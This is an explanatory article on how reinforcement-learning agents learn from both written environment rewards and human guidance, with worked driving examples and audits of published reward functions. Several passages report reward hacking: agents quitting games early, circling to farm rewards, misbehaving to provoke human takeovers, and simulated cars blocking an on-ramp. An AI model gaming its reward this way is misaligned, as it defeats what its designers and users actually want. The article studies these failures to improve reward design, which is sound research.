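# Environment reward functions and human preferences: how far they agree, and what happens when agents learn from both

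## Written rewards, human guidance, and which of them counts as the standard

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Somebody has to write the function that produces those numbers. MetaDrive's designers wrote one for their simulator, which researchers use to train and test self-driving agents. The agent gets one point for each metre it moves along its lane, plus a small bonus for speed. It gets 10 points for arriving and loses 5 for crashing or leaving the road, according to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*.

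A person watching a simulated car usually wants more from it than the written reward covers. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) had people supervise agents in MetaDrive and other simulators. They encouraged the supervisors to take over whenever the car seemed to be in danger, broke a traffic rule or drove in a way they would not have driven themselves. MetaDrive's default reward has no term for jerky steering or following too closely, and the setting that reduces the reward for driving off-centre in the lane is off by default. The written reward and the supervisor's guidance both direct the car towards its destination, but they are different instructions, and an agent can learn from both at once.

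### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The *state* is the situation the agent faces at one moment. A MetaDrive agent perceives it through 240 simulated distance readings with a range of 50 metres, and through its own speed, heading, steering angle and the position of the next checkpoints on its route. An *action* is what the agent does next, here how far it turns the wheel and how hard it accelerates or brakes. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps states to actions. The states, actions, rewards and rules by which one state follows another together form a Markov decision process, or MDP.

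The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a drive, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Most algorithms also multiply a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Discounting makes MetaDrive's reward encourage faster driving. On a 300-metre route with ten steps per second, a car at a steady 40 km/h needs 270 steps and collects roughly 320 points. At 80 km/h it earns twice the speed bonus per step but takes half as many steps, so its total is about the same. Without discounting, the speed bonus therefore gives the agent no reason to drive faster. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the benchmark experiments of *MetaDrive* (2021), the slow drive is worth about 109 points at the start and the fast one about 174, because the fast car covers the distance sooner.

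The *action value*, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent approaching a slow lorry might estimate 90 for changing lanes and 70 for braking, so it would change lanes. Many algorithms learn these estimates first and derive the policy from them.

### Four forms of human guidance

The simplest guidance a supervisor can give is a *rating*, which marks the agent's behaviour as good or bad or gives it a number. The supervisor needs judgement but no skill at the task. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes one experiment in which an agent trained on ratings ended up outperforming the people who had trained it. It is hard to know what a rating means, and algorithms make different assumptions. Some treat it as a reward for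 the action. Others treat it as a judgement of whether the action was better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour, which fits people's habit of praising less as the agent improves. Zhang and colleagues report that whether these algorithms converge depends critically on whether the assumed meaning matches the actual one.

In a *demonstration* the person drives and the agent learns from the recording. The agent can copy the actions directly, or an algorithm can infer a reward that would explain them. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note that nobody can reliably identify the reward from behaviour alone, and that the agent struggles to do better than its teacher. They add that people often demonstrate something other than the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. Even a perfect copy of a supervisor's driving, for example,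 might not give her the ride she wants as a passenger.

In an *intervention*, the supervisor watches the agent act, takes control when something goes wrong, and hands control back when the trouble is over. Each takeover marks the agent's intended action as bad and shows what the person did instead. Peng and colleagues' method, Proxy Value Propagation, directly assigns low Q-values to the agent's intended actions and high Q-values to the person's. Peng and colleagues also treat the absence of a takeover as a sign of approval. This is reasonable while the supervisor is paying attention, which they list as an assumption.

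A *comparison* asks the person which of two short clips of behaviour she prefers. In preference-based learning, an algorithm uses many such answers to fit a reward model, a function that predicts which behaviour a person would choose, and then trains the agent on that model. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(R(A) − R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

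Here R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two clips, and the sigmoid function turns the difference between them into a probability. Fitting the reward model means adjusting R until the predicted probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible. Suppose that in two-second clips, the car in A covers 20 metres smoothly behind another vehicle, while the car in B covers 25 metres and swerves to get past. If the reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, the difference is 2, and the model predicts that the person will choose A 88% of the time. MetaDrive's own reward puts B about 5 points ahead, which in the same formula predicts that the person will choose A less than 1% of the time.

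The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every clip changes no prediction. The size of a difference reflects how consistently people choose. If they preferred A 98 times in 100 instead of 88, the fitted gap would grow from 2 to about 4, though people need not care twice as much about the swerve. A point from the reward model therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of metres of road, and anyone who trains on both the reward model and a written reward, usually through a weighted sum, has to choose the weight. Combining different people's answers raises the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes such feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, and a single R fitted to several people's answers is a compromise between them.

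### When a written reward is wrong

The *native reward* is the reward function that comes with an environment, such as MetaDrive's. The *ground-truth objective* is what the people concerned actually want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *proxy reward* is any reward function used in training in place of that objective. Native rewards often serve as proxies, and so do reward models fitted to people's comparisons.

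A proxy is *misspecified* only if its best policy does worse on the ground-truth objective than some other available policy, so it can leave out a great deal without being misspecified. The designers of highway-env, another driving simulator, rely on this when they reward progress and penalise collisions but deliberately leave out safe following distances. They expect the agent to learn to keep its distance anyway, because the car in front may brake at any time. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) instead adds reward terms for steering angle and yaw rate (how fast the car rotates) when training in MetaDrive.

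The highway-env argument is limited because good behaviour can emerge without its own reward only where bad behaviour lowers the reward in some other way. Tailgating eventually does this by causing a crash. A rough ride without collisions may never lower the reward, so an agent rewarded only on speed and collisions has little reason to drive smoothly, even if passengers care about it.

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on a proxy reward while doing badly on the ground-truth objective. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that left a game early to avoid losing points, and others that kept collecting intermediate rewards without reaching the goal. Human signals can be hacked too. Peng and colleagues considered giving the agent a reward of +1 for human actions during a takeover, but in a preliminary experiment the agent learned nothing. Their explanation is that the agent earned this reward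 for every step under human control, so it did best by misbehaving until the supervisor took over.

### Two opposite starting assumptions

Researchers who combine written rewards with human guidance disagree about which of the two can be mistaken. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, described the written reward as "flawless by definition", since it determines which behaviour is optimal. They considered human ratings informative but flawed, because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Their TAMER+RL approach used ratings to speed up learning from the written reward. They called a combination successful if it earned more of the written reward than either source did alone, over the whole run or at its end. They also wanted the influence of the ratings to fade, so that the set of optimal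 policies stayed the same. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, again explicitly assumed that only the written reward specifies optimal behaviour, and treated the model of human ratings as guidance rather than an objective.

For the test tasks, it was hard to dispute using the written reward as the standard. In mountain car, for example, a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to reach the top, and it loses a point for every step until it gets there. The reward therefore measures exactly how quickly the car arrives, which is the goal of the task.

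For driving on public roads, the same two researchers and three colleagues instead treat the written reward as a draft that may be wrong. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the correct reward for a real task is rarely clear. A driving reward should account for the interests of passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers, regulators and nearby residents, and how much each group counts will vary with the vehicle and the region. Kaufmann and colleagues go further and restrict their survey to methods in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective. They exclude work in which a person merely helps the agent with a task that someone has already defined.

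Both positions can be right because they suit different tasks. Knox and Stone noted in 2010 that a person training a service robot would probably have no written measure of success. Readers get confused when they apply a result from one kind of task to the other.

The finding that adding the native reward to human guidance did not help means different things depending on which of them defines success. If the written reward does, the added signal was correct by assumption, so the failure must lie in the learning, through too little data, a badly chosen weight, or interference between the two signals' updates. If people define success, the agent may also have learned the native reward well and become worse in their eyes as a result. The native return helps to tell these cases apart. When it rises while people's approval falls, the reward probably conflicts with what they want. When both fall,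 the learning process is the first thing to suspect.

### The measure of success

Peng and colleagues obtained a result of this kind. They take people as the standard, but they evaluate agents with the simulator's statistics, such as the share of drives that reach the destination, and call these a proxy for human preferences. In MetaDrive, adding the native reward to the interventions lowered that share from 86% to 76%. Crashes per drive also fell from 0.90 to 0.77, a drop within the spread across repeated runs without the reward. The reward therefore did harm for anyone who cares most about arriving, but it did not increase crashes and may have reduced them slightly.

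They suggest that the native reward might not match human preferences. That may be true, but the return also fell, from 354 to 319. If the agent had pursued the native reward at the expense of its supervisors' wishes, it should have collected more of that reward, so difficulty in learning explains these numbers at least as well. They report no spread for the variant with the native reward, and the differences are too small to show which explanation is right.

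People who write a reward function may evaluate agents by a different measure. The experiments in *MetaDrive* train agents on the native reward but use success rate to measure how well they handle new roads, because a long route yields more reward than a short one driven equally well. Knox and colleagues recommend that, where possible, the return from the true reward also be the main evaluation measure. They report finding no research on measuring how well such a function matches stakeholders' interests.

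Researchers can also test a reward without training an agent on it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) measures how closely a learned reward's ranking of a set of trajectories matches that of a ground-truth reward. This avoids resource-intensive training and covers poor behaviour as well as good. But a trained agent favours the trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest, so a few errors there can do more damage than one would expect from high overall agreement.

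When annotators are simulated, it is easy to miss which standard a study applies. The true reward is not observable in humans, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) points out, and many studies replace the person with a program that labels behaviour using the environment's own reward. If they also score the trained agent on that reward, the written function is still the standard, even though the method is meant for learning from people. Such an experiment can test an algorithm, but it cannot show whether the environment's reward differs from what users want. The practice is common. A review cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their authors.

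People's judgements can depend on when they are asked, so studies with real people still have to decide which judgements to use. *RLHS* (2025) compares language models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback that takes simulated later consequences into account. Users were more satisfied at the time with the models trained on immediate feedback, but the other models did better on users' ratings in hindsight and on a separate measure of how well the outcome had served them.

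## Theory: when adding a second reward changes what the agent should do

A weighted sum of a written reward and human guidance can change which behaviour is best for the agent. Let J_native(π) be the return that policy π can expect from the native reward, and J_human(π) its expected return from a reward fitted to people's guidance. The agent then maximises the combined objective

J(π) = J_native(π) + λ · J_human(π)

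where the weight λ is positive. Suppose a car can drive in only three ways:

| Policy | Native return | Human return | Combined, λ = 1 | Combined, λ = 3 | Combined, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 10 | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Fast | 120 | 4 | 124 | 132 | 144 |
| Reckless | 140 | −10 | 130 | 110 | 80 |

Switching from fast to reckless driving gains 20 points of native reward and loses 14 points of human reward, so reckless driving has the highest combined reward when λ, the weight on the human reward, is below 20/14, or about 1.43. Switching from careful to fast driving gains 30 native points and loses 6 human points, so fast driving scores highest when λ is between about 1.43 and 5. Above 5, careful driving scores highest.

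If people define success, only a weight above 5 on the human reward makes the right behavior optimal. The human reward alone would do the same, so the native reward can then help only by speeding up learning. If the native reward defines success, the weight must stay below 1.43. Between 1.43 and 5, driving fast earns the most combined reward, though neither reward ranks it first on its own.

These thresholds depend on the scale of the reward model, since doubling every human score halves them. With a weighted sum, a compromise can also fail to be the best policy at any weight. If fast driving earned 100 native points instead of 120, it would never be the best policy, and the best policy would switch directly from reckless to careful driving at λ = 2.5.

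### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a second reward does not harm the optimum if some policy is best on both rewards. That policy then maximises every weighted sum with positive weights, and only other policies that are best on both can equal it. This condition holds when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. In that case, any change to the policy that raises the sum also raises each reward, so stopping training early cannot leave the agent better on one reward and worse on the other.

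Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a different kind of harmless addition, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for moving from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a drive through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted payments are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

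Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions can't change it.

If a car drives a 300-metre route without discounting and the potential is minus the remaining distance, the car earns 10 points for getting 10 metres closer and loses them if it turns back. Every completed drive earns a total of 300 points. A drive that ends in a crash halfway also earns 300, because the potential jumps from −150 to zero at the crash. Leaving out the 150 points awarded at the crash, which look perverse, in effect adds a 150-point penalty for crashing halfway, so the added reward is no longer neutral.

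Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't rule out that any other transformation, apart from rescaling the reward, will make a suboptimal policy look best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the proof needs an assumption about which transitions are possible, and that later work weakened this assumption. For one known task, more transformations are harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all those that preserve its optimal policies.

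Because of this guarantee, human feedback that enters only as a potential cannot correct a bad native reward. Shaping adds the same amount to the total reward for careful, fast and reckless driving, so a supervisor's feedback can help the car learn sooner but cannot change which of the three it should learn.

### Hackable and correlated proxies

How often will two rewards agree closely enough for the sum to be safe? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if there are two policies π and π′ such that

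J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of rewards is hackable if one policy can beat another on one reward and lose to it on the other, as careful driving does against fast driving in the driving example. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and either reward can be added to the other at any positive weight without reversing which of two policies is better. If one policy has a higher true return than another, its return on the added reward is at least as high, so its weighted sum is also higher.

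A proxy reward that leaves something out can still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. One that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

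The robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Once policies can also choose at random, almost no pair of rewards still ranks every policy the same way. Suppose three driving styles have native returns of 100, 60 and 0 and human returns of 10, 1 and 0, so both rewards rank them in the same order. A policy that picks the best or worst style by coin toss before each drive averages 50 native points and 5 human points. The middle style earns 60 and 1, so the native reward ranks it above the coin-toss policy and the human reward ranks it below.

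A policy's return is linear in its visit counts, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Over a solid region, two non-constant linear functions either rise in the same direction or there is some direction in which one rises while the other falls. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one return while lowering the other. They prove that, over all stochastic policies, an unhackable pair must order the policies identically unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy are considered.

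They also stated that other unhackable pairs always exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to that theorem the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With two policies, for instance, any second reward that distinguishes between them either matches the first reward's order or reverses it.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is a strict test. For combined objectives, it is stricter than necessary. The coin-tossing car makes its two rewards hackable, but both rewards rank the same driving style highest, as does every weighted sum of them. The conflict matters only if training stops before the agent reaches that style. Skalse and colleagues defend the strict definition by arguing that reinforcement learning often does stop short, so nobody can assume the agent will reach the optimum.

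*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. It defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. Average speed correlates with short commutes when everyone drives normally, but cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the on-ramp, which kept the motorway fast and left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

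For mixing, this means that agreement between the native reward and a supervisor on recorded human drives is weak reassurance, because the sum can still send the agent into situations those drives never contained. The definition of hacking is also lenient. Suppose people define success and ordinary drivers drive fast, which has a human score of 4. At λ = 1 the optimal car drives recklessly and scores −10, which counts as hacking. At λ = 3 it drives fast, which does not count as hacking. The objective at λ = 3 is still misspecified in the sense used in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), because careful driving was available and scores 10.

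### Why human feedback is hard to add up

Summing rewards makes sense only if each number pays for what happened at that step. People who rate an action tend to take its consequences into account. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes two ways in which algorithms allow for this. TAMER, the rating method that Knox and Stone built on, treats a rating as the long-term value of the action under an ideal policy that the trainer has in mind. COACH compares the action with the agent's usual behaviour and treats the rating as an *advantage*:

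A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

V^π(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s under its policy. It equals the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. For the car behind a slow lorry, changing lanes has a Q-value of 90 and braking has a Q-value of 70. If the car does each half the time, V is 80 and changing lanes has an advantage of +10. Once it always changes lanes, V is 90 and the advantage is zero. Praise therefore fades as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced COACH, derives this pattern from the advantage function.

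Treating such feedback as a per-step reward can reward an agent for going in circles. Suppose a car is two turns from its destination, where the native reward gives 10 points and the episode ends. The supervisor gives +2 for each turn towards the destination and −1 for each turn away. The direct route earns 4 human points. A turn towards the destination followed by a turn back earns 1, and the car can repeat this loop. Without discounting, and if circling doesn't reduce the native reward, each extra loop adds λ points to the combined objective, where λ is the weight on the human reward. For any positive λ, the best policy is to circle for as long as possible.

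The ratings themselves are correct, because a car that picked the highest-rated turn at each junction would drive straight to its destination. This is one reason to use ratings to choose actions instead of adding them to the reward. If the supervisor had given −2 for turning away, her ratings would have been differences in potential, and the ratings around each loop would have summed to zero. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) cites a 2015 experiment in which people's feedback tended to reflect how good an action was. When this feedback was interpreted as immediate reward, it gave the agent a reason to stay in states that were worth nothing.

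Comparisons between clips raise the same difficulty, because the standard Bradley-Terry model scores each clip by its summed rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the one that departs less from optimal behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

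regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the return that an optimal policy would collect from a state onwards. It equals minus the sum of the optimal advantages in the clip. In their example, every step costs one point, and one clip shows two steps towards the goal while another shows two steps away from it. Both sum to −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, which in the same sigmoid formula predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

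One experiment tested whether regret or summed reward better predicts people's choices, using 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned to play a delivery game on a grid. The regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50% (geometric means). Regret fits better, but much of what people chose remains unexplained. The players had also been taught the game's written reward as sums of money, so the experiment shows how people express an objective they have been taught. It doesn't show what they would have wanted without one.

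How researchers ask people for their preferences can also change the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that training people to judge by either regret or summed reward made their answers fit the corresponding preference model more closely. Changing only the wording of the question also had an effect in some settings. What a fitted reward model means therefore depends partly on the interface used to collect its data.

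According to Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, if people compare clips by regret, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage A*. An exact A* can be used as a reward without changing the optimal policy, because it equals the person's true reward plus potential-based shaping with Φ = V*. The same holds when A* replaces the human reward in the combined objective. Over a whole drive, the optimal advantages sum to the human return minus the best available human return, so the human scores of 10, 4 and −10 in the three-policy example all drop by 10, to 0, −6 and −20, and the thresholds stay at 1.43 and 5.

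Learned advantages contain errors, which add up when an agent repeats a loop. An exact A* is zero for the best action and negative for all others, so a loop's total can never be positive. If errors make the total even slightly positive, an agent maximising it has a reason never to finish. Of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with simulated preferences, 75 showed a difference in performance between maximising the learned function as a reward and just taking the action with the highest learned advantage. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method performed better.

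Comparisons also don't determine what constant is added to the reward at every step, which matters when drives differ in length. On the 300-metre route, the 40 km/h drive takes 135 more steps than the 80 km/h drive, so adding 0.5 per step gives it 67.5 more points. In a combined objective with λ = 1, that difference could outweigh all the preferences people expressed about how the car should drive.

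The most severe failure comes from rewarding the agent for being in a promising state. Marklund and colleagues describe an environment with three states: a common state, an intermediate goal where the agent loses 1 point per step, and a final goal that gives M points and returns the agent to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state takes one step and succeeds with a small probability ε. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the right policy keeps moving through all three states and averages about 0.19 points per step.

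Now suppose the learned reward pays +1 at the intermediate goal, a twentieth of the final prize, because people approve of getting there. Staying there earns 1 point of learned reward per step, while the full cycle averages about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. The paper connects this with an agent trained on a learned reward in the game Montezuma's Revenge, which remained at the top of a ladder it was supposed to use to reach a key.

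They also prove that the standard method can produce such a reward. If people compare single moves from the same state by the value of the states they lead to, and the reward model takes only the state as input, the fitted reward is the value function plus a constant. This is compatible with the reassuring result about advantages, because an advantage gives the agent no reward for waiting in a good position when the right action is to move on, whereas a value rewards the agent for being in that position. The difference depends partly on whether the designer lets the reward model take the action into account.

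### Staying close to a human policy

Human guidance can also enter as a *reference policy*, usually one that imitates people. The agent maximises the native reward minus a penalty for departing from that policy. At a single state, the objective is

Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log[π(a) / π_human(a)]

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies match and grows as they separate. The weight β sets the price of departing. To find the best policy, add a term ν(Σ π(a) − 1) to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

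Q(a) − β(log[π(a) / π_human(a)] + 1) + ν = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ π_human(a) · exp(Q(a) / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation and describes the result as the base policy tilted by the reward. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the same form holds for decisions over many steps, provided that Q also includes the penalties the agent will incur later.

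This is also a combined objective, because expanding the logarithm splits the penalty into a reward of β log π_human(a), which is higher for actions that people take more often, and a bonus for acting unpredictably. Unlike summed ratings, these two terms never add up to more than zero, so the agent cannot build up reward from them by going in circles.

Suppose that people behind the slow lorry brake 80% of the time, change lanes 19% of the time and pass on the hard shoulder 1% of the time. The native reward doesn't penalise using the shoulder, so passing there has the highest Q-value, 100, compared with 90 for changing lanes and 70 for braking.

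| β | Brake | Change lanes | Hard shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own behaviour | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 20 | 59% | 38% | 3% |
| 5 | 5% | 68% | 27% |
| 2 | 0% | 11% | 89% |

An error that raises an action's Q-value by Δ multiplies the action's odds by exp(Δ/β). If the shoulder's Q-value is 30 points too high, its odds rise by a factor of 4.5 at β = 20 and by more than three million at β = 2. The penalty therefore limits the damage when people rarely take the harmful action and β is large compared with the error.

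The same penalty also preserves people's mistakes. At β = 20, the car still brakes 59% of the time, although the Q-value of changing lanes is 20 points higher. Braking this often is a mistake if the Q-values are right, but desirable if passengers prefer to wait behind the lorry. The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on how often people take each action. An action that people never take keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

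Small departures from the base policy can also add up. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a simulated insulin controller on a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin, and scored it on a second written function for the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost the same as the base policy, but over time it leads to dangerous glucose levels. The health score, in thousands of points, was −72.6 for the base policy and −599 after training on the proxy alone. The best KL penalty on actions brought it back to −73.4, which prevented the collapse in health scores but didn't improve on the base policy. In their traffic simulation, the same kind of penalty did improve on the base policy, scoring −1.33 compared with −2.28.

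They recommend penalising differences in *occupancy*, the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. They measure the difference by the χ² divergence, the average of μ(s, a)/μ_base(s, a) − 1 over the new policy's behaviour, where μ is occupancy. If the proxy has correlation r with the true reward under the base policy, then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

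with each improvement in standard deviations of its own reward. Let r be 0.8 and the proxy improvement 1. At χ² = 1 the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. At χ² = 4 the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. The insulin controller with this penalty scored −47.6, close to the −43.4 it reached when trained on the health function itself. In practice a designer rarely knows r, because measuring it requires the true reward, and the bound promises only an improvement on the base policy. If that policy is poor, the agent may be too.

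### Wrong optimum or failed training

The policy that maximizes a combined objective can be the wrong one, as at λ = 3 when people wanted careful driving, and more training then makes the problem worse. In other cases the best policy is acceptable but the agent fails to learn it, which more training may solve.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it can affect how quickly an agent learns that policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial Q-values already include the potential. A bad potential therefore has the same effect as bad initial Q-values. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), it can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. The agent may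 still end up with a worse policy if training ends before it has corrected those values.

Differences in scale can cause similar trouble. If one part of an algorithm pulls the Q-value of an approved action towards 1 while a native return in the hundreds pulls it towards 300, the larger signal can overwhelm the smaller one. Rescaling the reward is one remedy, but Knox and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that it may disturb any other loss terms used to train a reward model.

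Human feedback also arrives late. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses ratings of −1, 0 or 1 and shifts each one back by a set delay to the behaviour it was meant for. The original COACH experiments used a delay of 0.2 seconds, and the later ones just over a second. In MetaDrive a second is ten steps, and at 80 km/h the car covers 22 metres in that time. A native reward for the current step and a rating for something ten steps earlier can then push the same action in opposite directions, even if the supervisor's judgement of both steps matches the native reward.

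When human guidance takes the form of a reward, researchers can tell whether the training or the objective is at fault by scoring several policies on the combined objective. At λ = 3, careful driving scores 120 and fast driving 132. If the trained car drives carefully, training has stopped short, because fast driving scores higher. If it drives fast and people dislike the result, the objective is at fault. For objectives with a KL penalty, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves that the shortfall between a policy's score and the best policy's score equals β times the policy's expected cumulative KL divergence from the best policy. A shortfall of zero means that the agent has fully learned the objective, including any flaws in it.

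## Inspecting published reward functions: what they pay for

Anyone can score a few drives by hand under a published reward function to see which earns the most, without training an agent. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues did this for papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving. They reviewed 19 publications, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and arbitrarily picked ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive. Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for the missing details of the other nine.

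The inspection used eight checks. A reward is faulty if it contains unsafe shaping, ranks drives differently than people do, tolerates too much risk, or has a loophole that trained agents exploit. Missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, design by trial and error, and an incomplete problem description are only warning signs.

### A crash, a parked car and a completed trip

To check whether a reward function ranks outcomes as people would, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking place. They did not survey anyone, but presumed that any appropriate set of stakeholders would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain collision.

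The reward published with the CARLA driving simulator pays 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 points for fully leaving the lane and, as Knox and colleagues read it, 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h, the undiscounted returns are:

- crash halfway: 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501
- parked: 0
- completed trip: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003

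This comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of them scored the crash above the parked car. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Most of the seven give points for distance or speed at every step, so a car that crashes halfway through a trip still earns about half the points, and the crash penalty is too small to cancel them.

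### The crash rate a reward tolerates

The two rewards that passed can still favour a dangerous driver over a parked car. Let S, I and C be the returns for a completed trip, an idle car and a crash halfway, and suppose a car completes n trips for every crash. Driving and parking earn the same when

nS + C = (n + 1)I, so n = (I − C) / (S − I)

For each crash, the car drives n full routes plus half of the route on which it crashes, or n + 0.5 route lengths. One of the two reward functions is for turning at an intersection, a route of about 20 metres. It subtracts 0.01 points per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. The other, from a system called LeTS-Drive, is for 40-metre drives through crowds. It subtracts small amounts for time and acceleration, and a large amount for collisions, which increases with speed.

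| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed | Trips per crash (n) | Break-even distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 25.1 | 1.02 km |

Knox and colleagues give −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, a figure that omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty. Their break-even distance of 1.02 km, however, matches the corrected return in the table.

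They compared these distances with police-reported crash rates in the United States. They estimated that a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about once every 2,000 km, by multiplying that age group's crash risk by 37. Under all nine reward functions, a car that crashed this often would still score higher by driving than by staying parked. Under the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, this would hold even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often, or about once per kilometre.

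The comparison is rough because police don't hear about every collision and the break-even distances depend on the length of the test routes. With the same three returns on a one-kilometre route, the intersection reward would break even at 5.6 km per crash. The time limit matters too, because a parked car loses points at every step. If the parked LeTS-Drive car stopped losing points after 60 seconds instead of 120, its break-even distance would rise to 3.2 km. Neither change would bring the break-even distance close to 2,000 km.

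### MetaDrive's reward under the same checks

MetaDrive's default reward also fails the ranking check. On a 300-metre route at 40 km/h, a completed drive scores about 323 points, a drive that ends in a crash halfway scores about 152, and a parked car scores zero. A car that crashed halfway through every trip would outscore the parked one unless the crash penalty rose from 5 points to at least 157. For parking to outscore driving with one crash every 2,000 km, the penalty would have to be about 2.2 million points.

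Discounting makes the ranking worse. With γ = 0.99, a car that drives at 80 km/h and crashes halfway collects about 111 points, slightly more than the 109 it collects for completing the whole route safely at 40 km/h.

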